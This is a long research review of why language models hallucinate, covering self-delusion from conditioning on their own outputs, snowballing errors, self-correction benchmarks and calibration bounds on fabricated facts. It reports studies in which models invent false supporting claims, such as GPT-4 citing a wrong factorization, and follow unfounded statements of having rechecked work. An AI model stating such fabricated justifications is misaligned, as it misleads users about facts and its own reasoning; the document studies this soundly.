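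P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

Only the user's words contribute factors, one each. The model's word still appears in the last factor because the user may have been replying to it.

Suppose a composer is equally likely to come from Vienna or Graz, and biographers name the right town 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. The model guesses Vienna. The user then adds that the composer's first teacher was an organist in Graz, which is four times as likely for a composer from Graz as for one from Vienna. This remark is the only evidence, and it should lower the probability of Vienna from 50 to 20 percent. But a model that conditions on its own guess as if a biographer had written it starts from odds of 19 to 1 for Vienna. Dividing those odds by 4 still leaves Vienna at 83 percent.

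The fast-food conversation is a less convincing illustration. Ortega and colleagues attribute the error to the system conditioning on its own sentences as it would on any other input. But by the time the customer repeats the question, the system has named cheeseburgers once and tacos once. If its own statements count as evidence, these two roughly cancel, and the customer's correction should decide the answer in favor of tacos. A system that returns to cheeseburgers has failed to use the correction, which is a different fault from treating its own output as evidence.

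The problem could also spread beyond a single conversation. If a model's output ends up on the web and developers train the next model on it, nothing marks the claims in it as guesses. Ortega and colleagues expect such retraining to confirm the model's existing delusions.

Changing a setting is not enough to apply the corrected formula to an ordinary language model, because such a model has no separate input for words it wrote itself. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training the model differently, with an expert who knows θ showing what they would have done at each step.

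### When the delusion disappears

If θ is available to the model before it acts, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same result. When the model already has the prize's location, its own choice adds no information about the boxes, because no uncertainty about θ remains. In the biography example, θ is available if the prompt contains the register entry or the model learned the fact in pretraining.

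Observations that reveal θ only indirectly can have nearly the same effect. Suppose the user in the Vienna example supplies five independent details, each four times as likely if the composer came from Graz. Together they favor Graz by 1,024 to 1, which outweighs the 19 to 1 in favor of Vienna from the model's own word. A conditioning model then gives Vienna a probability of less than 2 percent, and an intervening model about 0.1 percent.

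The model does better when the details come first, because it will then almost certainly name Graz on its own, and treating its own output as evidence does little harm. If the details come after a wrong guess, they have to outweigh it. If the biographers in the training text never made mistakes, the guess counts as infinitely strong evidence, and in theory no number of details would be enough. Real training text contains errors, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

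The delusion is therefore most likely when an assistant writes at length about something obscure in response to a short prompt.

### A birthplace mentioned twice

The bandit example is a strong case for intervening, but a model writing a biography on its own doesn't get a new observation after each sentence, as it would after each pull of a bandit's arm.

Suppose a text mentions the composer's birthplace twice, Vienna and Graz are equally likely, and the authors being imitated always know the right town. Suppose also that each mention depends only on what the author knew. A model that conditions on its own output draws the first town at random, then gives that town probability 1 at the second mention and repeats it. The text never contradicts itself, but it is right only half the time.

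An intervening model also draws the first town at random, but does not treat it as evidence of the birthplace. Vienna and Graz are still equally likely, so it draws again for the second mention. Both mentions are right in a quarter of cases and wrong in another quarter. In the remaining half, the two mentions name different towns. If the text mentioned the birthplace five times, all five would name the same town only one time in sixteen.

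Each mention of the composer's birthplace is right half the time under either method, so intervening makes the errors independent of one another but doesn't make the model's statements more accurate. Independent errors have some value, because a reader who sees both towns can tell that the model doesn't know, just as DeepSeek-V3's three different answers to a question about a birthday showed that it didn't know the date. Consistent text gives the reader no such clue. Still, few people would want an assistant that changes the composer's birthplace between paragraphs.

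The convergence proof does not apply here because it assumes that hypotheses which remain indistinguishable call for the same actions. Without observations, the model can never distinguish Vienna from Graz, yet the two call for different words.

Real authors would complicate the calculation slightly because they correct their mistakes. A biographer who knew the composer came from Graz would correct "Vienna" if she noticed it in her draft, and a model that imitated her might make corrections too. But the model's corrections would be as random as its original claims, and half the corrections would replace a true statement with a false one. Finished books also contain few such corrections for a model to learn from.

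Neither method makes the model hedge. Intervening stops the model from treating its own words as evidence about θ, so the probability of Vienna correctly stays at 50 percent after the first mention. That probability would justify writing "possibly Vienna", but the model chooses its words by imitating someone who knew the answer and would not write "possibly".

### Treating a whole answer as one action

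Ortega and colleagues may have had a way around the contradictions in mind. They write in their introduction that actions "or action groups" must count as interventions. They do not define "action groups", but they later remark that language might need variables at several levels, such as topics, sentences and words.

One natural reading is that a group is everything the model writes before it next hears from the user. Inside the group, the model conditions on its own words as usual. This amounts to drawing one value of θ and keeping it, so both mentions name the same town. When the user replies, the model treats the whole answer g as a single intervention:

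P(θ | do(g), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, g).

The user's remark about the organist would then bring Vienna down to 20 percent, as it should, however often the answer had mentioned Vienna.

Ortega and Braun had already suggested something similar for a control problem. They imagined two possible environments, one that rewards the agent for choosing action A k times in a row and one that rewards it for choosing action B k times in a row. An ideal planner tries k As, and if no reward comes, it must be in the other environment. Their rule draws a new hypothesis before every action, so it mixes As and Bs at random until a long enough run occurs. That takes about 2^k actions, or roughly a million when k is 20. They proposed keeping the same hypothesis for several steps, but added that this can also fail if the environment changes over time, for example if the required run keeps getting longer.

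The remedy has drawbacks for text. Within one answer, the model still gives the composer a Viennese childhood and a Viennese teacher because of a random draw, so a user who reads only that answer gets exactly what ordinary conditioning would have produced. In its next answer, the model draws again and may say that the same composer went to school in Graz. Shorter groups would produce more contradictions, and longer groups would let an invented fact shape more of the text.

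Grouping should help most when reliable information arrives between the groups, such as when the model looks something up after each paragraph. The model would then give the search result full weight, without counting its earlier guess as evidence against it. In a long answer written without outside information, grouping changes nothing until the answer is finished.

### The same hidden cause in research on imitation

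Accounts differ on whether this problem was new. Ortega and colleagues credit its discovery to Ortega and Braun, and in a footnote they call it "unrelated to the problem arising from observational confounding". Among other works, the footnote cites one on invariant risk minimization, a method for stopping predictors from relying on correlations that hold only in the training data. But Douglas and colleagues use "observational confounding" to mean self-delusion itself, and write that imitation learning researchers had already described the same problem.

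*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first published in 2020) takes its main example from highway driving. Drones film traffic from above, and a model learns from the footage when drivers accelerate. The drivers also react to the tail light of the car in front, which the drones cannot see. In a simple numerical version of the example, the driver always earns a reward of 1. A model that copies the driver's behavior perfectly, as far as the footage shows it, earns an average of 0.5.

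They also proved that, given a diagram of what causes what, a model can match the expert's results exactly when it sees enough variables to block every connection between action and outcome other than the action's own effect. An unseen tail light that influenced the driver but didn't otherwise affect the outcome would do no harm. If the model sees everything the expert used, ordinary behavior cloning is enough.

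In the prize-or-frog problem, the model opens the wrong box half the time because it doesn't know where the prize is. Intervening doesn't fix this, because an intervening model has to guess too. Self-delusion begins after the choice, when the model takes its own choice as evidence that the prize must be inside. Zhang and colleagues analyze a single decision, so their model never reads its own earlier choice. Douglas and colleagues are right that both problems have the same hidden cause, but the false certainty about the box is a separate error. Ortega and Braun's first paper described it about a decade before the work on tail lights.

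The term "confounding" often covers two kinds of hidden cause. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish variables that the expert sees and the imitator does not from noise that neither sees. The parish register is a variable that only the expert sees.

An imitator that ignores such variables can perform very badly. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) compared methods on a set of control tasks with hidden confounders. Every method that ignored causes failed to learn meaningful behavior, while the two new causal methods did much better on long tasks and sometimes outperformed the expert. The new methods use causal knowledge of the task to choose which variables the imitator should rely on. For ordinary text, nobody has a diagram of what all the authors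 knew, and Ortega and colleagues concede that θ may include things no one has thought of.

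## Whether language models build on their own errors

The "Maxwell" example from Douglas and colleagues, in which a model guesses a paper's author and then defends the guess, is only an illustration. Their experiments used small models trained on simple games, so they leave open whether real language models behave this way. An experiment on real language models would have to show that the first error makes the second more likely, and that this happens because the model treats its own statement as evidence of what is true. Finding several errors in one answer is not enough, because a model that has learned nothing about the paper will probably get the author, the year and the journal wrong even if no mistake influences the next.

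### False answers with false explanations

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third asked whether any series of the flights listed in the prompt connected two cities. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every other question was no. ChatGPT answered about 40 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17 percent correctly.

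Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4, for example, said 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked the same model about the false claim alone, such as whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The researchers called this pattern hallucination snowballing.

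Models that wrote "No, it isn't prime" without having found a factor went on to supply one anyway, which fits the imitation account well. People who write that sentence have usually found a factor, so a factor should come next in the text.

But the models also answered before reasoning. Both started more than 95 percent of their answers with yes or no, and theoretical results suggest that a network of this kind cannot reliably test large numbers for primality in the single step that produces one word. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions and to at most 10 percent on the primes and 30 percent on the flights. Answering too early therefore explains most of the first errors, but not why the models then produced false claims to support them. About 95 percent of the wrong answers that remained under the new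 prompt still included a claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately.

The new session is a weak point in the design because it does more than remove the model's earlier "No". It also replaces a hard question with an easy one and removes the need to justify an answer. GPT-4 might have rejected the factor 13 just as readily in the original conversation if someone else had proposed it.

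### Errors that cluster in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers from newer models by checking whether each claim was supported and whether the claim before it was. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made an unsupported claim 29 percent of the time after a supported one, which implies about 50 percent after an unsupported one.

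The paper's title overstates the case against large models. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy declined faster over the course of an answer than the smallest model's, but was still far better at the end. Its rate of unsupported claims rose by about 150 percent, from 11 percent to roughly 28 percent, while the smallest model's rose by only 14 percent, from 63 percent to roughly 72 percent.

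Unsupported claims could also cluster because neighboring claims are about equally hard. Chakrabarti restricted the comparison to answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. This controls for topics that are obscure throughout, but not for topics that are obscure only in part, such as a composer whose career is documented but whose childhood isn't.

Chakrabarti therefore also tried an intervention. While a model wrote, a program compared its predictions with a stronger model's and shifted probability away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. Doing this only between one unsupported claim and the next prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second claims. The adjustment keeps the average disagreement constant, and he takes the result as causal evidence that errors compound. But it still uses a better-informed model to steer the text, which might prevent false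 claims even if the earlier error had no influence.

His measurements of uncertainty bear more directly on self-delusion. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28 to 34 percent lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series. A model that conditions on its own guess should show this pattern, because it would be uncertain when making the first guess and much less uncertain about whatever follows from it.

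### A history of wrong sums

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of uneven topics by setting the error rate themselves. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained everything the model needed, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet by turn 15, even the best of the seven models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

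Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose. Conversation length alone had little effect on very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but past errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and report it in more realistic agent tasks too, including simulated online shopping.

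This is strong evidence that errors cause more errors, but it is an odd case of self-delusion because of how turns were scored. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. A model that treated its wrong totals as correct and added properly would therefore have scored full marks. The models scored lower because they became less accurate at adding.

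A history full of wrong sums looks like the work of someone who is bad at sums, so a model trained to continue text may produce more wrong sums. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe a drift toward a personality that makes errors. The hidden information would then be the author's competence, as in the card game of Douglas and colleagues, rather than any fact about the dictionary. The experiment does not show whether it matters who made the mistakes, because all of the planted errors were in the model's own turns.

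### The same statement from two sources

An experimenter can isolate self-delusion by showing a model the same false statement in two otherwise identical prompts, once as the model's own and once as someone else's. If only the statement's wording matters, the model should respond the same way both times.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, came close to this design with 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. In one version of each problem the user's message contained the error, such as "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1. In the other version the same words stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

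1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error),

which is 0 if the source makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average was 64.5 percent. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97 percent on school mathematics problems, so it reached the right answer only 3 percent as often when the error was in its own turn.

Tsui acknowledges that the two versions differ in more than authorship. A user's message containing an error still needs a reply, while "The answer is 3" in the model's own turn already looks like a finished answer. Adding "Wait" after it reduced the blind spot by 89 percent, which suggests that the models often had the right answer available but stopped before giving it.

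Tests with planted errors also exaggerate how much it would help in practice to attribute a model's errors to the user. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. He treats this as a lower limit on the share they had the knowledge to catch. Most of the rest may come from gaps in knowledge, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't correct an error about it, whether the error is attributed to the model or the user.

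*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models use a false claim in their final answer. On arithmetic problems it had originally solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, about 83 percent of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3 percent of the time when the same claim came from a user, a calculator or a stored memory. Each setting had only 30 problems, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

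In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models to check their work and counted how often the models named and rejected a mistaken claim. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 17 percent of cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 70 percent when a copy also appeared as a stored memory. Repeating the claim inside the reasoning raised the rate by only about 7 points, so repetition alone does not explain the increase. Putting the claim in a neutral wrapper with no role label raised the rate by 23 points. The effect therefore comes partly from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text and partly from the label.

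The 83 percent figure needs some caution because, in the main experiment, the same model often recalculated the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. How far a false claim spreads therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt. The resistance to outside claims was also fragile, since a one-sentence instruction to treat the stored memory as true raised adoption from 3.3 to 70 percent.

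The effect is smaller when the text stays in place and only its stated author changes. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers, with or without a clause attributing the argument to the model itself. With the clause, every model changed its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 18.7 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results suggest that the larger gaps depend more on where a statement appears in the conversation than on whether the model recognizes who wrote it.

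These results don't quite match the simplest version of the theory. A model that conditions on every word alike would rely on its own claims as much as on the user's, and one that treated its own words as interventions would rely on them less. The models in these experiments relied on them more. One plausible reason is that in fine-tuning data, the user's turns come from people who ask questions and are sometimes mistaken, while the replies come from people whose job was to be right. A model that has learned this difference will treat a statement in the assistant's turn as if one of those people had written it, even when the statement is the model's own guess.

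Tsui's survey of training data supports part of this explanation. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median answer contained none of the words that usually signal a correction, such as "wait", "however" or "hold on". Authors who knew the answer, or who edited their text before submitting it, had nothing to correct in the final text.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models typically disown words planted in their turn, calling them unintentional. A model that spots planted errors in this way may correct them more readily than its own, so a test that relies on planted errors could overstate how well the model corrects itself.

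### Does the model's own answer count as evidence?

Another experiment comes close to directly testing the formulas for conditioning and intervening. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Since the answer came from the model's own probabilities, seeing it should not change those probabilities.

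When Gemma received no other information, its confidence in its first answer almost exactly matched an ideal observer's if that answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high and it never switched answers. When a fictitious second model gave the opposite answer, Gemma switched 85 percent of the time if its own answer was hidden and 39 percent if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

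Even when its own answer was visible, the model gave opposing advice about twice the weight that an ideal observer would have given it. When the answer was hidden, it gave the advice about 2.6 times the ideal weight. An unsupported claim may therefore do most harm in a long answer that nobody interrupts. Once a user objects, the greater danger could be that the model gives up a correct answer.

Another possible explanation is that the model simply copies its earlier answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even, then displayed one of them as the model's earlier answer. The model switched 75 percent of the time when the displayed answer was wrong and 9 percent when it was right, so its response still depended on the question. But the question was very easy, and a model might copy more when it is unsure of a city's latitude.

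*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to association. A wrong word in the text strengthens learned links to other wrong words, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. This could explain much of the clustering that Chakrabarti measured. It does not easily explain the results of Chen and colleagues, because an association should work the same way whether the words appear in a calculator's output or in the model's own reasoning.

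A habit of consistency is harder to distinguish from self-delusion. Authors seldom contradict themselves in finished text, so a model that imitates them learns to stay consistent with what it has written. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of giving the same answer again, which such a habit would also raise. The models that invented factorizations in 2023 did more than repeat themselves, since they made new false claims to fit the old one, but a habit of consistency would produce that too. It makes little difference to the reader of a biography which of the two produced the composer's Viennese childhood, but it matters for the remedy, because a model that merely avoids contradicting itself might only need practice at retracting its claims.

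### Models that check their own steps

Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, and this working often includes checks and changes of direction. Tsui found that such models had a small or negative blind spot, where a negative one means that they recovered better from their own errors than from the user's. Qwen3 allows a close comparison because the same model can run with or without thinking. The table gives Tsui's figures for how often each version reached the right answer after an error in its own turn, averaged over three datasets.

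| Model | Without thinking | With "Wait" added | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10% | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33% | 86% | 88% |

Sinha and colleagues found that turning thinking on also removed the effect of past errors on running totals. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and the models did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Deleting the history also helped models without thinking, but telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. Much of the benefit may therefore come from working the answer out afresh. This gives the model's earlier answer no weight, which is the correct treatment under the theory of interventions.

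Chen and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 named the planted mistake in every trial, whatever its source, although there were only 57 trials. The smaller reasoning model gpt-oss-20B named the mistake 77 percent of the time when the claim was its own, and changing the source made no significant difference. But Qwen3-30B, with reasoning switched on, caught 53 percent of the errors in its own reasoning and 30 percentage points more when the claim also appeared as a stored memory. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of any remaining gap in the newest systems is uncertain.

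These tests also favor reasoning models because nearly all the tests use arithmetic or logic, where the model can work out the answer again from the prompt. But if a model writes "Wait" after saying that an obscure person was "born in Vienna", it can only draw on the same uncertain memory. Rechecking can also correct a factual error when the model has learned the fact but misstated it, as the senator questions showed.

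A written claim to have checked an answer can mislead a model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted agents mid-reasoning and added a sentence saying that they had looked at the grid again and found a different move to be correct, though no such check had taken place. When the model had given its preferred move a probability below 70 percent, it always switched to the move named in the sentence. Even at 95 percent or above, it switched in 62.5 percent of cases. People who write that they have looked again usually have, so this is another case of the "Maxwell" problem, with an unfounded correction in place of an unfounded claim.

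*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, also treats self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable. It cites evidence that this kind of self-correction can lower accuracy. It also cites a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct by reviewing their own work. If so, making models stronger will not solve the problem.

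Early mistakes have lasting effects in agents. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong move, whereas agents that compared possible futures often did. But a wrong move also changes the agent's situation, so the agent can fail later without believing anything false.

Outside feedback can help an agent recover from errors it fails to notice. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents tend to overlook their own mistakes but recover because their environment exposes those mistakes. Agents that operate ordinary computer programs notice more often that something has gone wrong, but they get less such feedback and stay stuck.

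## Rare facts, calibration and whether a model can tell what it does not know

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, put a lower limit on how often a pretrained model will invent facts. The limit comes mainly from counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, and it doesn't depend on what the people who wrote that text knew.

### Facts seen once

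The result covers arbitrary facts, which a reader could not work out from any rule, such as birthdays or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn to compare numbers. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal training text, in which every document is true, contains at most one arbitrary fact, and is drawn independently at random from the same source.

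The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next document will state a fact missing from a collection of n documents. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the collection, divided by n. It works because this fraction is the chance that a document picked at random from the collection states a fact found in none of the others, and the next document is in almost the same position. If 20 percent of the documents contain a fact seen nowhere else, about 20 percent of future documents will contain a fact the collection lacks.

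To allow for those new facts, a model that forecasts text well gives about 20 percent of its probability to statements it has never seen. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one. Nearly all of that 20 percent therefore goes to false statements, so about 20 percent of the statements sampled from the model will be false.

The facts seen once matter to the argument only as a measure of how much the collection leaves out. The model could memorize all of them and the argument would still hold, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. More text doesn't necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows.

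In their formula, which holds for at least 99 percent of possible training sets,

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n,

M is the share of the n documents whose fact appears nowhere else, F is the number of true facts of this kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. To measure miscalibration, one groups statements to which the model assigns similar probabilities, compares how often each group appears in the model's output and in real text, and adds up the differences. The formula also assumes that no unseen statement is noticeably more likely to be true than the others.

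For lunches, the possible false statements far outnumber the true ones, so the third term is negligible. For birthdays, that term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which makes the formula useless unless nearly every fact appears only once. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the result also becomes vacuous when the corpus is too large, and that Kalai and Vempala need a further assumption about probabilities to avoid this.

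### Recognizing true statements and writing them

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues obtained a stronger result by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognizing them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the source of the training text and half are false ones drawn at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Write |V| for the number of valid statements, err_iiv for the share of test items the model misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?"), and err for the share of its own output that is false. Then

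err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements that it rates above the threshold and how often those same statements appear in real text.

To see why the formula holds, suppose first that δ is zero. Let b be how often real text produces true statements that the model rejects. Since δ is zero, the model also gives a total probability of b to everything it rejects. At most |V|/|E| of this goes to true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false statements. Let f be the fraction of all false statements that the model accepts. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they add at least f. False statements therefore make up at least b + f − |V|/|E| of the model's output. Since the test is half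 true and half false, err_iiv is (b + f)/2, which explains the factor of 2. If δ isn't zero, the lower bound drops by δ.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the true statements in the test and none of the false ones, which makes its misclassification rate one half. The formula then gives a lower limit on the error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73 percent.

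Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If one multiplied all the probabilities above the threshold by a number slightly different from 1 and rescaled, the training loss would change at a rate of exactly δ. When δ is large, this simple adjustment could therefore lower the loss.

A model can avoid the limit by being badly calibrated. If authors state a birthday in 90 percent of examples and write "I don't know" in the rest, a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors and has a δ of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says it doesn't know. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that closely match the text they learned from. They attribute its persistence after later training to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

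### The limit for birthdays

When each example consists of a question and an answer, and the right answers follow no pattern, the result becomes

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The singleton rate, s, is the share of examples that contain the only answer to their question anywhere in the training data. An example in which the author says "I don't know" does not count as an answer.

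Suppose the data contains 100 million birthday examples with a singleton rate of 20 percent. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 1.5, so a model with a δ of zero must give a false birthday at least 18.0 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to this limit, with an error rate of at most 20.1 percent in this example. With a million examples the lower limit is 7.7 percent, and with ten thousand it falls below zero.

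Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect hallucinations on at least 20 percent of them. The first 20 percent is a share of training examples, not of people. If 100 famous people account for 800 examples and 200 obscure people for one each, two thirds of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20 percent. The formula also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so users who ask mainly about obscure people would see more errors.

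The comparison between writing and recognizing also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which chooses each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its next word depends only on "out of", so it can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence is equally likely to begin with "She" or "He", the model will be wrong at least half the time.

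### An experiment with film credits

The number of facts that appear only once in web text is hard to change, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built their own training sets from the film database IMDb. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of facts seen once by repeating some statements far more often than others. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own.

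As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. The theory predicts a rise, but a calibrated model should have reached nearly 100 percent. The bigram models became more miscalibrated as the share of facts seen once rose, which lowers the minimum rate of false statements that the theory predicts. They also had another source of error. A model that chooses a film's year after seeing only its genre can mix up two films even when it has seen the facts about both. Repeating a few statements many times leaves fewer films to mix up, which may account for some of the effect.

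Miao and Kearns also changed calibration without changing the share of facts seen exactly once. They counted a small part of the training data twice, which made the model overconfident about those statements and left less probability for invented ones. The method reduced hallucination by up to 40 percent. They also tested it on fine-tuned language models, where it significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight configurations. However, a model trained this way may bring up the repeated facts when nobody asked about them.

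An earlier version of the study put more than a thousand invented statements into the prompt of Gemini, Google's language model, and asked it for more. The model produced more false statements when more of those in the prompt appeared only once. But the study found no relationship when the number of repetitions followed a bell-shaped distribution, which only allowed the share of statements appearing once to vary between 70 and 90 percent. The effect may therefore be too small to see over such a narrow range, or it may depend partly on a few statements being repeated very often.

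### Two explanations of the same false birthday

Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true, though they never mention what authors knew. People can reliably write true statements about arbitrary facts only if they have looked them up, remembered them or witnessed them, so the documents' authors are better informed than the model about every fact it hasn't seen. For a birthday missing from the training text, Kalai and Vempala's explanation and the one based on better-informed authors are the same calculation. The hidden information is one of 365 dates, the author always knows it, and the model's best forecast is an average over all of them.

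Kalai and Vempala's result and the imitation argument differ on facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala point out that most article titles appear several times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, so their result gives no reason to expect a model to invent references. Models were nevertheless notorious for doing so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store all the titles. The imitation argument also needs that assumption, but it explains why a model that hasn't stored a title will still produce something that looks like an exact one. The model is imitating people who usually have the exact title in front of them when they cite an article.

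The statistical argument estimates how often a model will lack a fact, and the imitation argument explains why it then makes an unhedged claim. Kalai and Vempala touch on the second point in a footnote, where they remark that a model is unlikely to stop partway and admit it doesn't know, because the training text contains no such retractions. Neither of their results covers what happens after a first error. An answer counts as one error whether it contains one false statement or ten, so further errors caused by self-delusion would not change the rate.

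Whether more cautious authors would affect the two explanations differently depends on how they expressed their caution. Suppose half of the examples that give the corpus's only answer about a person said "I don't know" instead. In the birthday example, the singleton rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent and the lower limit would fall by 10 points. The imitation argument gives the same result, because the model would decline to answer about half the time when it lacked a date.

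Suppose the authors know every date but always write "I believe she was born on March 3." The imitation argument implies that the model would learn to write "I believe" before every date, including Einstein's birthday. It would sound less overconfident about obscure people and needlessly doubtful about famous ones, but it would get just as many dates wrong. Its statistical error rate would fall only if a wrong date after "I believe" did not count as an error.

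### Fifty answers to one question

Neither explanation implies that a model lacks an internal sign of its own ignorance. Kalai and Vempala note that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text. Most remedies for fabrication depend on such a sign, because a model can learn to abstain in the right places only if its internal state when guessing differs from its state when recalling a fact.

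One possible sign that a model does not know an answer is disagreement among its repeated answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated in this sense, answers shared by 70 percent of its samples are right about 70 percent of the time.

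Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on nearly all trivia and mathematics questions when they answered directly, and models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest. The paper attributes this to the training loss. If a model were right only 60 percent of the time when 70 percent of its samples agreed, it could lower its loss by giving the most common answer less probability. Pretraining should make corrections like this as long as the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its own answers will be distributed.

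Chat models were often miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence, and the cause seems to be the type of training they had received. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model, the pretrained version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor answers that a judge preferred. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which penalizes miscalibration, so it can teach a model to word every guess as a fact without removing the disagreement between its guesses. But this comparison covers only one family of models, and its results may not carry over to fine-tuning on facts that a model doesn't know.

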